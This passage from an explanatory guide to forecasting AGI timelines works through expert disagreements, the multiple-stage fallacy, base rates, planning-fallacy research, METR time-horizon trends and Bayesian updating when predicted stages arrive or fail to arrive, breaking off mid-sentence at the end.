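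Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for delays. According to Habryka and colleagues, he cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law doesn't apply to extending a trend. He argued that after decades of steady improvement in computer chips, nobody halves the slope from today onwards to allow for overoptimistic planning.

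This is a good answer for stages dated from a measured trend, since past delays have already slowed the trend. It is less convincing for stages that require a company to do something new. Kokotajlo partly conceded this to Cotra, saying he no longer believed his assumption that at least one AI company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest way to AGI. He attributed the mistake partly to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take, and thought that correcting it made his AGI forecast a few years later.

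### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use a list of ten steps to estimate the probability of AGI itself. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. They estimate the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones succeed.

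| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
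| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argues that people can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing enough steps on the way to it. His main example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

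One of the errors Yudkowsky describes is failing to update enough on the earlier steps. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying five of them gives 3%. The correct answer is

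0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.126

or about 13%, four times as high. By the time four steps have succeeded, AGI is probably one of the easy problems, and the fifth step has an 83% chance.

The other error is to leave out alternative routes. If a list includes a step that the outcome doesn't need, multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one path. Many people also hesitate to give any step 98% or 99%, which greatly lowers the result when there are many steps. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 98% give 82%.

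Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They acknowledged that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but argued that each of their estimates was conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. For example, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built much faster in a world on course for AGI than otherwise. They also thought such a world would face a higher risk of war and disruptive regulation, so conditioning lowered some of their estimates. They kept the steps general, without assuming any particular algorithm, to allow for different routes.

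The arithmetic is sound, and anyone who accepts the ten conditional probabilities has to accept 0.4%. It is also fair to ask people with higher forecasts where they disagree, and a critic who just says "multiple-stage fallacy" hasn't identified which number is wrong. Raising the lowest number from 16% to 80% brings the total only to 2%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would need a geometric mean probability of 79%.

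One way to check whether an argument commits the fallacy is to look for a future in which the outcome happens without one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition requires robots because it includes physical work, but an AI could match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work without them. If the AI only had to exist, and not to transform the economy, it would not need an enormous expansion of chips and power either. Leaving out those two steps and keeping the other numbers gives a probability of 1.4%. The demanding definition therefore explains some of the low result, but most of it comes from the estimates for algorithms, learning and cost.

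The second check is to estimate the probability of several steps together. The table's estimates for the five derailment risks imply a 38% chance of avoiding them all. The forecaster can imagine that it is 2043, the algorithms work, AGI is cheap to run, and companies have already built the robots, chip factories and power plants, then estimate how likely it is that a war or one of the other four risks has still kept transformative AGI from arriving. A war serious enough to do that would probably have stopped many of the factories from being built too, so if the 46% for chips and power already includes the risk of war, it covers most of that risk. The chance of avoiding derailment should then be well above 38%. If the forecaster assumed peace when estimating the 46%, the derailment estimates can stay as they are. If the direct estimate differs from the product of the separate estimates, at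 least one of the numbers needs to change.

The first check shows why multiplying the probabilities of the 2023 scenario's stages doesn't give the probability of AGI by 2027. Stage 4 requires a popular AI assistant, but a company could keep its best system private and use it only for research. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of Kokotajlo's whole story, which leaves out futures where AGI arrives by 2027 without the company releasing an assistant.

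## Comparing the scenario's dates with base rates and trends

A base rate is how often something has happened by any route, so it doesn't depend on the forecaster listing the right steps. A forecaster can use base rates to check a single stage, by looking at how long similar events have taken, or the outcome, by looking at how often people reach a goal this ambitious. Where someone has measured progress for several years, the forecaster can also extend the trend and see whether it reaches a stage by the scenario's date for it.

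### Reference classes for a single stage

Stages 1 and 3 of the 2023 scenario, one year apart, each bring a bigger and better model. To judge that gap, a forecaster needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to compare. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The gaps were 8, 15 and 34 months, so they were getting longer and only the first was as short as a year. But any lab could release the models in the scenario, and neither has to be as large a step as GPT-4 was from GPT-3. If the class includes other companies' models and intermediate versions such as GPT-3.5, the gaps are much shorter and a year looks ordinary.

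Cotra used a reference class to predict how fast AI would master a new set of tests. In late 2023 and early 2024, she helped fund several tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She compared them with MATH, an earlier test of mathematical problem-solving. AI systems had got about halfway to the top of MATH in a year and a half and needed roughly another year for the rest, so she expected the new tests to last two to three years. About a year after the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, she commented on it that AI seemed likely to master them in one to one and a half years. With so few members in her reference class, she had little idea of how much the time could vary.

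Stage 4, in which millions of people give an assistant their passwords, requires reliability as well as skill. Cotra compared these assistants to self-driving cars. Five to ten years before the dialogue, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or adversarial situations, yet the cars were only starting to become viable in 2023. If assistants followed the same course, stage 4 would come years late. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems can make errors as long as they notice them and recover. By that argument, cars are a poor comparison for AI that writes code, because a programmer can undo a bad edit, but a better one for AI that spends people's money.

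For stages that depend on wide use, the natural reference class is the spread of earlier tools. Erdil thought that even if companies could run perfect digital copies of a productive person, the economic effects would take a few years to appear, and perhaps a decade, because people wouldn't start using the copies at once.

Different reference classes give different estimates, so it is safer to choose two or three before looking up how long their cases took. Otherwise a forecaster can easily keep whichever class matches the scenario. If the estimates are six months, eighteen months and five years, an author who dates the stage at six months should be able to explain why the quickest class fits best.

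### A base rate for AGI

Nobody has built AGI, so a base rate for it has to come from years of trying without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, learning each year only how much researchers had put into AI and that AGI did not yet exist.

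He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an event's chance from its track record when nothing else is known. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The rule assumes every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

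Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He replaces the 50% with a first-year chance of 1 in *X*. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of AGI in the next *m* years, after *n* years without it, works out as

P(AGI within *m* years) = *m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *X* = 2, this is Laplace's rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With *X* = 300, the chance falls to 4%.

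To choose *X*, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. He also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research or in the computing power developers use. Both have been growing fast, so many more trials fit into the years before 2036. The table gives his results for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

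| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All twelve figures come from the same history of failure to build AGI, and the largest is 28 times the smallest. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

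The same formula gives a base rate for the 2023 scenario. At the end of 2023 the field had gone 67 years without AGI. With *X* = 300, the chance of AGI in the four years to the end of 2027 was 4 ÷ 370, or 1.1%. With *X* = 100 and counting from 2000, it was 3.2%. Even Erdil's starting credence of 6% was well above both base rates.

The 1.1% base rate leaves out everything people had learned about language models, so it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's forecast. It does show how much evidence each forecaster claimed to have before the scenario began. Moving from 1.1% to Erdil's 6% takes 2.5 bits of evidence, while reaching Cotra's 20% takes 4.5 and Kokotajlo's 50% takes 6.5. Kokotajlo's five stages add only another 4.2 bits for him. Most of his case for AGI by 2027 therefore rested on what he already believed in November 2023, and someone who wants to challenge his date could reasonably start with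 those beliefs.

### Adding years or multiplying them

Cotra shared Erdil's worry that Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for delays. She pointed out that when the forecast is only four years, doubts about how well models learn, how robust they are or how quickly companies act nearly all push the date later, because there is so little time for them to push it earlier. When asked why this wouldn't be equally true of twenty years, she made the base-rate argument that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes to society over twenty years than over four.

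Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how large the correction for delays should be. Erdil would multiply the time remaining, as he would for any forecast, and thought it was a bad method to add a fixed number of years without a strong reason specific to the subject. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He thought the planning fallacy affected imagined steps but not extended trends, so he multiplied only the shorter timelines, which he thought relied more on imagined steps. He told Habryka and colleagues that he could quite easily see AGI arriving in 2025, and had doubled the two years until then to get his median of 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add something like 15 years.

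For a near-term scenario, the two rules give almost the same date. The 2023 story covers a little under three years, from November 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Doubling that period puts superintelligent AGI in about May 2029, and adding three years puts it in the third quarter of 2029. The choice matters much more for long forecasts. Cotra's median of 13 years would become 26 with doubling and 16 with three years added.

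Most of Kokotajlo's scenario needs a correction by his own rule. Trends in computing power partly support the predictions of bigger models in stages 1 and 3, but nobody had trend data on how long it takes to turn a model into a popular assistant, fix its remaining faults, or hand over a company's research to it.

### What studies of planning found

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their nearly finished honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64% longer. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

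The students also gave a date for the case in which everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Fewer than half of them (48.7%) finished by then. These pessimistic predictions averaged 48.6 days and were less biased than the best guesses, but they were no more accurate for individual students, missing by 23.2 days on average compared with 22.6. Adding time to every forecast can correct the average without showing which forecasts are wrong. Students whose best guess was a later date usually did finish later (a correlation of 0.77). Similarly, a scenario can put its stages in a sensible order and still date them all too early.

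When Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting, most of their thoughts were about how they would do the task, and few were about how long similar tasks had taken them. They tended to blame past delays on outside causes that wouldn't recur. The bias disappeared in an experiment that told people to connect their past experience with the prediction. Knowing about past delays is therefore not enough, and a scenario's author should write down why earlier AI forecasts were late and whether the same causes could return. *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

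In the last of the 1994 studies, observers predicted when other people would finish and made the opposite error, expecting the tasks to take too long. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, was partly forecasting his own industry's progress, while Cotra and Erdil were outside it. The research therefore gives a reason to suspect that his dates are too early and that theirs are too late.

Large projects, which resemble building AGI more than a thesis does, have run late by much more. The Sydney Opera House was due to open in 1963 and opened in 1973. It cost $102 million instead of the planned $7 million. Buehler and colleagues cite it as one of several famous cases, but famous cases are a poor sample. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) avoids this problem by using a sample of 258 transport projects. Their final costs were on average 28% above the forecast,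 with averages of 45% for railways and 20% for roads.

Bent Flyvbjerg later helped turn such data into a method called *reference class forecasting*. The planner finds the spread of overruns among similar past projects and raises the new estimate by enough to cover a chosen share of them. Adding the median overrun covers half of the cases, while covering 80% requires adding the overrun that only a fifth of the projects exceeded.

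A scenario's author can do something similar with time, but only for the steps that no trend supports. Suppose the steps leading to stages 2, 4, 5 and 6 of the 2023 scenario each take 64% longer than planned, as the theses did, and the step to stage 3 takes the six months Kokotajlo gave it. The story then ends about 15 months later, in the last quarter of 2027. The 64% is a placeholder, since nobody has collected a good set of past AI plans with their intended and actual dates.

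### Checking a stage against a trend

A trend check asks how fast progress would have to be for a stage to arrive on time. METR's time horizon is useful for this because it grows roughly exponentially. The number of doublings the stage requires, and the doubling time this implies, are

doublings = log₂(horizon the stage requires ÷ current horizon)

implied doubling time = months until the stage ÷ doublings

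Suppose a scenario says that by March 2027, AI will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. METR estimated this time horizon at at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026. Going from 16 hours to 167 in a year takes 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. AI would reach a 167-hour horizon in January 2027 at the faster rate and in January 2028 at the slower one.

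Much of the work lies in deciding which horizon the stage really requires. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated several of the adjustments. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only 3 hours at 80%. He also guessed that AI's horizon on ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company was about half its horizon on METR's tasks, which are easier to check. Applied to the same stage, these two adjustments change the result a good deal:

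| What the stage requires by March 2027 | Doublings from March 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks like METR's, 50% success | 3.4 | 3.5 months |
| Month-long tasks inside an AI company, 50% success | 4.4 | 2.7 months |
| Month-long tasks like METR's, 80% success | 5.8 | 2.1 months |
| Month-long tasks inside an AI company, 80% success | 6.8 | 1.8 months |

A scenario's claim that AI "can do a month's work" could mean any of these. The first requires progress to continue at about its recent pace, and the last requires much faster progress.

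For some tasks the adjustment goes the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that on software work that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas, AI's horizon was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. An AI can write its own tests for such work and keep improving its solution until it passes them. By that estimate, AI had reached a month-long horizon on such work by March 2026. Greenblatt also thought that AI's judgement in less clear-cut cases was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. METR's trend will probably give too early a date for a stage that depends on choosing good research projects.

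The measurements are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and in May it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The starting point in the table is therefore a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure, and every stage in the table is well beyond that limit. If the starting point is off by a factor of two, each date moves by one doubling time, or about three months at the recent pace.

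### Greenblatt's test of "early 2027"

Greenblatt used a trend to test Anthropic's forecast for "powerful AI", which the company described as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in a blog post about its recommendations to the US government that it expected such AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations themselves, it said only that such AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had given few earlier predictions that anyone could check, so Greenblatt wrote out what would have to happen first. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, using the sequence in *AI 2027* compressed into about 60% of the time.

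| Date | What AI can do in an AI company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours, half the time | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | |
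| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research and development | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

The scenario's time horizon grows from 1.5 hours in October 2025 to two working weeks, or 80 hours, in June 2026. That is 5.7 doublings in eight months, or one every 1.4 months, compared with about one every 3.5 months for METR's horizon during 2025. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower than in the table, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

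Greenblatt thought that meeting the date would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. He used a base rate of about one such breakthrough every ten years in the automation of software engineering, which implies about a 12% chance of one in the 16 months from November 2025. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not, partly because making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Halving the 12% to account for this gives 6%. He doesn't present his figure as the result of this calculation, but it is consistent with his reasons.

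He took most seriously the objection that the trend was weak evidence. AI agents could barely do software engineering 18 months earlier, so most of the trend came from models that were hardly capable of the work, and time horizons might be the wrong measure to extend. This objection made him more uncertain and led him to give more weight to very fast progress. He also said in advance that if events matched the table up to June 2026, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, a change of 1.5 bits.

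In 2026 he nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. New models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He had badly underestimated AI on tasks that are easy to check, where he had expected time horizons about 4 times as long as METR's rather than 20 times. His extension of METR's trend was also too slow, since METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about nine months before the end of 2026. Powerful AI by early 2027 still looks unlikely under the revised forecast. In his account it comes after the automation of research, which he gave less than a 30% chance of happening even by the end of 2028, almost two years later.

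Cotra made a similar mistake. She published forecasts for 2026 in January, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Together with her earlier estimate for the agent tests, there are three cases in which a careful forecaster relied on past progress and underestimated AI in software. Although three cases are few, and two are from the same person, they do not support a blanket rule that AI takes longer than expected.

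Dating a scenario's successive stages from published medians can make the story slower than the forecaster expects. In Greenblatt's revision, the median date for AI contributing more than humans to AI research was about 3.5 years before the median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Yet he expected a gap of only about 1.75 years if the first milestone came before 2035. The medians are further apart because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further out.

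### Combining a model with a base rate

A forecaster who finds a scenario's reasoning convincing but its base rate low can give some weight to each. Suppose a detailed model of AI progress implies a 40% chance of AGI within four years. The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is right in its essentials, and otherwise falls back on a base rate of 2% a year. Over four years the base rate gives 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The combined forecast is

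0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 7.8% ≈ 24%

A rate of 2% a year is generous. It corresponds to the highest figure in Davidson's table, 28% over 16 years, while his overall estimate of 8% corresponds to about 0.5% a year. But the choice between them makes little difference here:

| Weight on the model | With a base rate of 2% a year | With a base rate of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 11% |
| 50% | 24% | 21% |
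| 75% | 32% | 30% |

Most of the near-term probability comes from the model, so the weight given to the model matters more than the exact base rate. The base rate should describe worlds in which the model is wrong, but Davidson's estimates cover every way of reaching AGI, including the model's, so they may be too high for this purpose. Erdil's dates, for instance, moved much later when he assumed that the computing-based models of AI progress were wrong.

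Erdil considered his own weight of 50% on such models fairly high for a subject this uncertain. He compared his caution to that of some gamblers, who bet only a fraction of what their estimates would justify because those estimates may be wrong. In 2020, Kokotajlo had considered about half a dozen other approaches, including surveys of AI researchers and Davidson's base rates, and gave them some weight but not much. Cotra argued that models based on computing power deserved more weight because they were almost the only approach that had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting. Her example was a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil, who knew the forecast only secondhand, understood that in 1988 Moravec had predicted AI comparable to the human brain by around 2010. If it arrived in 2037, as Cotra's median implied, the wait would be 49 years instead of 22. Erdil didn't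 think a forecast that was off by more than a factor of two deserved much credit.

None of them had a formula for the weight. Davidson also set the initial weights on his different versions by intuition, then reduced the weights on versions under which the absence of AGI by 2020 was surprising. A forecaster can apply the same test to a model of AI progress by checking what it would have predicted five years ago and whether the base rate would have been more accurate.

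Another approach is to give weight to other experts' forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed experts should leave everyone with a wide spread of dates. Someone with a narrow spread has to believe that equally capable peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He thinks a forecaster "could do a lot worse" than to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023. He made the case for broad timelines again in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

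An equal mix of the three starting credences in AGI by 2027 is (50% + 20% + 6%) ÷ 3, or about 25%. This average depends on which forecasters are included. Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, so it partly counts one opinion twice. Averaging their two credences first, and then averaging the result with Erdil's, gives 20.5%. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and Erdil's earlier, as one would expect if the truth lay between them. Cotra's dates, which were already in the middle, have also moved earlier, so the three have not simply converged on their original average.

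Mixing in a base rate can also move the median a long way. If the model and the base rate get equal weight, the combined median is the year by which their probabilities of AGI add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives AGI a 50% chance within six years and 75% within fourteen. A base rate of 2% a year reaches 25% after fourteen years, so the combined median is fourteen years away instead of six. Two people using the same model can therefore report medians eight years apart if only one of them mixes in the base rate to allow for the model being wrong.

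## Updating when a stage arrives, arrives late or does not arrive

When a stage's date comes, a forecaster has to decide what its arrival or absence implies about the outcome. Either result is *informative* if its probability by that date differs between worlds where the outcome is near and worlds where it is not.

Take a forecaster with a 20% credence in AGI by the end of 2030. A scenario says that by the end of 2027, an AI assistant on general sale will reliably do people's shopping and book their travel. The forecaster gives this an 80% chance of happening on time if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 futures, these numbers give:

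| | Assistant by the end of 2027 | No assistant by then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No AGI by 2030 | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If the assistant arrives on time, the forecaster is in one of the 40 futures in the first column. AGI comes by 2030 in 16 of them, so the credence rises to 40%. If it doesn't, AGI comes by 2030 in 4 of the remaining 60, and the credence falls to 6.7%.

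### Updating in both directions

The average of the two new credences, weighted by how likely each is, equals the old one:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7% = 20%

This has to be so because sorting the 100 futures into two columns doesn't change how many of them contain AGI. This principle is called *conservation of expected evidence*. LessWrong's article of that name explains that it covers the size of an update as well as its direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the example, a 40% chance of rising 20 points balances a 60% chance of falling 13.3 points.

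Forecasters who would count a success but not a failure violate this principle. Suppose someone would go to 40% if the assistant arrived but stay at 20% if it didn't, on the grounds that it might still come next year. Their expected credence is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%, so before seeing any evidence they already expect to become more confident. A sceptic who would fall to 6.7% on a failure but stay at 20% on a success has the opposite problem, with an expected credence of 12%.

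One-sided updating distorts a forecast more when there are several stages. If three stages each have the same probabilities as the assistant, and are independent of one another given whether AGI arrives by 2030, then the chance that at least one arrives on time in a future without AGI by 2030 is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A forecaster who ignores failures would therefore finish at 40% or higher in about two-thirds of those futures.

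In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil stated only what they would believe if each stage arrived. Stage 4 would have raised Kokotajlo's probability from 70% to 90%. If he thought that stage was 60% likely once the first three had happened, he should have dropped to 40% if it didn't arrive on time. A forecaster who finds the implied drop too large has overstated either the rise or the stage's probability.

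Writing down both updates beforehand makes it harder to explain a failure away. Greenblatt did this when he tested Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He told readers of Redwood Research how far he would move if events kept pace with the fast timeline he had built, and what he would do if 2026 went as he expected. In the second case, he would lower his probability of fully automated AI research before 2029, because that probably required faster progress than the trend. He would also become more confident that current methods would reach powerful AI within 15 years, and probably within 10. He thought Anthropic should treat such a year as a dramatic failure of its view. But he added that events often don't happen when a well-calibrated forecaster gives them a 50% chance, so one missed date should not count too heavily against the people who predicted it.

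### When nothing happens

Greenblatt had already made an update of this kind. At the start of 2025, he saw fairly strong arguments that AI would improve unusually fast, perhaps reaching a time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by the time of GPT-5. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell less, from about 50% to 45%.

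The first change is 0.9 bits of evidence against the outcome and the second is 0.3 bits. A missing jump is stronger evidence against a near date because less time remains for progress to come some other way. Greenblatt thought automation by 2029 would probably require AI to manage month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The time horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He also saw a case for raising his 2033 forecast, since a steady year made the trend more trustworthy, but he didn't think this outweighed the missing jump.

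He did not report how likely he had thought the jump was. If he had given it a 25% chance, and its absence accounts for the whole fall in his forecast from 25% to 15%, then seeing the jump should have raised his forecast to 55%. Some of the fall may just reflect that less time remained before the 2029 deadline.

A stage's absence also becomes evidence gradually, before the deadline passes. Suppose the forecaster waiting for the assistant thought it had a 40% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027 if AGI was coming by 2030, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. If the assistant hasn't arrived by then, their credence in AGI by 2030 should fall from 20% to 14%. Waiting until the end of the year to drop from 20% to 6.7% would ignore the evidence from the earlier months.

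### The cost of a vague stage

These updates assume that everyone can tell whether the assistant has arrived. Suppose the scenario's only criterion is that assistants "become really useful", and the group asks judges to decide whether this has happened. If the stage has happened as the forecaster meant it, the judges call it "met" 90% of the time. If it hasn't, they still call it "met" 40% of the time, because some product looks close enough.

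If AGI is coming by 2030, the chance of a "met" verdict is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. The new credence after a "met" verdict is

0.2 × 0.80 ÷ (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 27%

instead of 40%. A "not met" verdict lowers it to 10% instead of 6.7%. By the value-of-information formula, the question is worth 0.12 bits when everyone can see the answer and 0.03 bits with these judges, so vagueness destroys almost three-quarters of its value.

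False "met" verdicts weaken the update on success more than missed arrivals do. If the judges cut false "met" verdicts from 40% to 10%, a "met" verdict would raise the credence to 35%, compared with only 27.5% if they stopped missing real arrivals instead. A group with little time to write clear criteria should therefore start by listing near misses that do not count.

Cotra had trouble judging some of her own forecasts when she scored ten of them in August 2026 with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. One forecast was that AI could organise a children's birthday party for about 20 guests. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Fable rated this as having probably happened without being documented, while Sol rated it as probably not having happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment but marked the result unclear. She had also given AI about a 20% chance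 of writing a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that AI couldn't explain such results well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

A numerical stage can be vague too if the measurement is imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A stage that required a 24-hour time horizon would have fallen well inside that interval, so the estimate couldn't show whether the stage had arrived.

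### A stage that arrives late

"Not by the end of 2027" covers both an assistant that arrives in March 2028 and one that never arrives. To separate these cases, the forecaster needs a probability for each possible delay. Splitting the futures without AGI by 2030 also helps, because a delay may affect the forecast for a later deadline differently. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance to AGI arriving between 2031 and 2040, and 50% to later or never. The middle columns below give the chance of each arrival time for the assistant in each kind of future, and the last two give the forecaster's new credences.

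| When the assistant arrives | If AGI comes by 2030 | If AGI comes in 2031–2040 | If AGI comes later or never | Credence in AGI by 2030 | Credence in AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 80% | 50% | 18% | 40% | 78% |
| During 2028 | 15% | 40% | 32% | 10% | 48% |
| After 2028 or never | 5% | 10% | 50% | 3% | 14% |

The starting credences in AGI were 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. If the assistant arrives up to a year late, the 2030 credence halves to 10% and the 2040 credence barely changes. The late arrival still raises the 2030 credence, which had fallen to 6.7% on 1 January 2028 because no assistant had appeared.

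Whether a stage counts as late depends on when the forecaster expected it, which may not be the scenario's date. Greenblatt considered the case where 2026 goes faster than he expected but slower than the fast timeline he had written for Anthropic's forecast. He would then expect AGI sooner, while he thought Anthropic should probably expect it later. A forecaster who gave a stage in an early scenario only a 10% chance of arriving on schedule should barely change their timeline when it doesn't.

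### A stage that arrives by another route

The forecaster might have thought the assistant's arrival would be informative because the assistant would have to learn unfamiliar tasks by itself. But it might arrive on time because a company paid programmers to write separate instructions for each of the thousand most popular shopping and travel websites. Its arrival would then be little evidence of whether AI could learn other jobs.

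The original 80% and 30% can be divided between the two routes:

| How the assistant arrives by the end of 2027 | If AGI comes by 2030 | If not | New credence in AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns new tasks by itself | 70% | 12% | 59% |
| Programmers write instructions for each site | 10% | 18% | 12% |

On these invented numbers, if the stage arrives on schedule by the second route, the forecaster's credence falls from 20% to 12%, because the hand-written version is what they would expect if general learning had proved too difficult. A forecaster who checks only whether the assistant exists would double their credence instead.

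Cotra tried to rule out this kind of substitution in advance. She was interested in video games mainly as a test of whether an AI can learn during several hours of play, so her forecasts excluded models trained specially for the game and software built around it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, and in June Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she counted as meeting her easier forecast. Her harder forecast was that an AI would match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game, after similar practice. One project's agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty, but they used software highly optimised for that game, so she did not count the result. The agents would have fallen short anyway, because they lost all 21 runs at a higher difficulty.

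### Stages that share a cause

Suppose the scenario has another stage for 2027, in which AI agents handle most customer complaints for large companies. Like the first stage, it has an 80% chance of arriving if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 30% chance if not. If the two stages are independent in both cases, seeing both arrive raises the credence in AGI by 2030 from 20% to 64%. Seeing five such stages arrive would raise it to 97%.

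But one better model could easily produce both the assistant and the complaint-handling agents. Once the assistant exists, the forecaster might give the agents a 90% chance if AGI is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The two arrivals then take the credence only to

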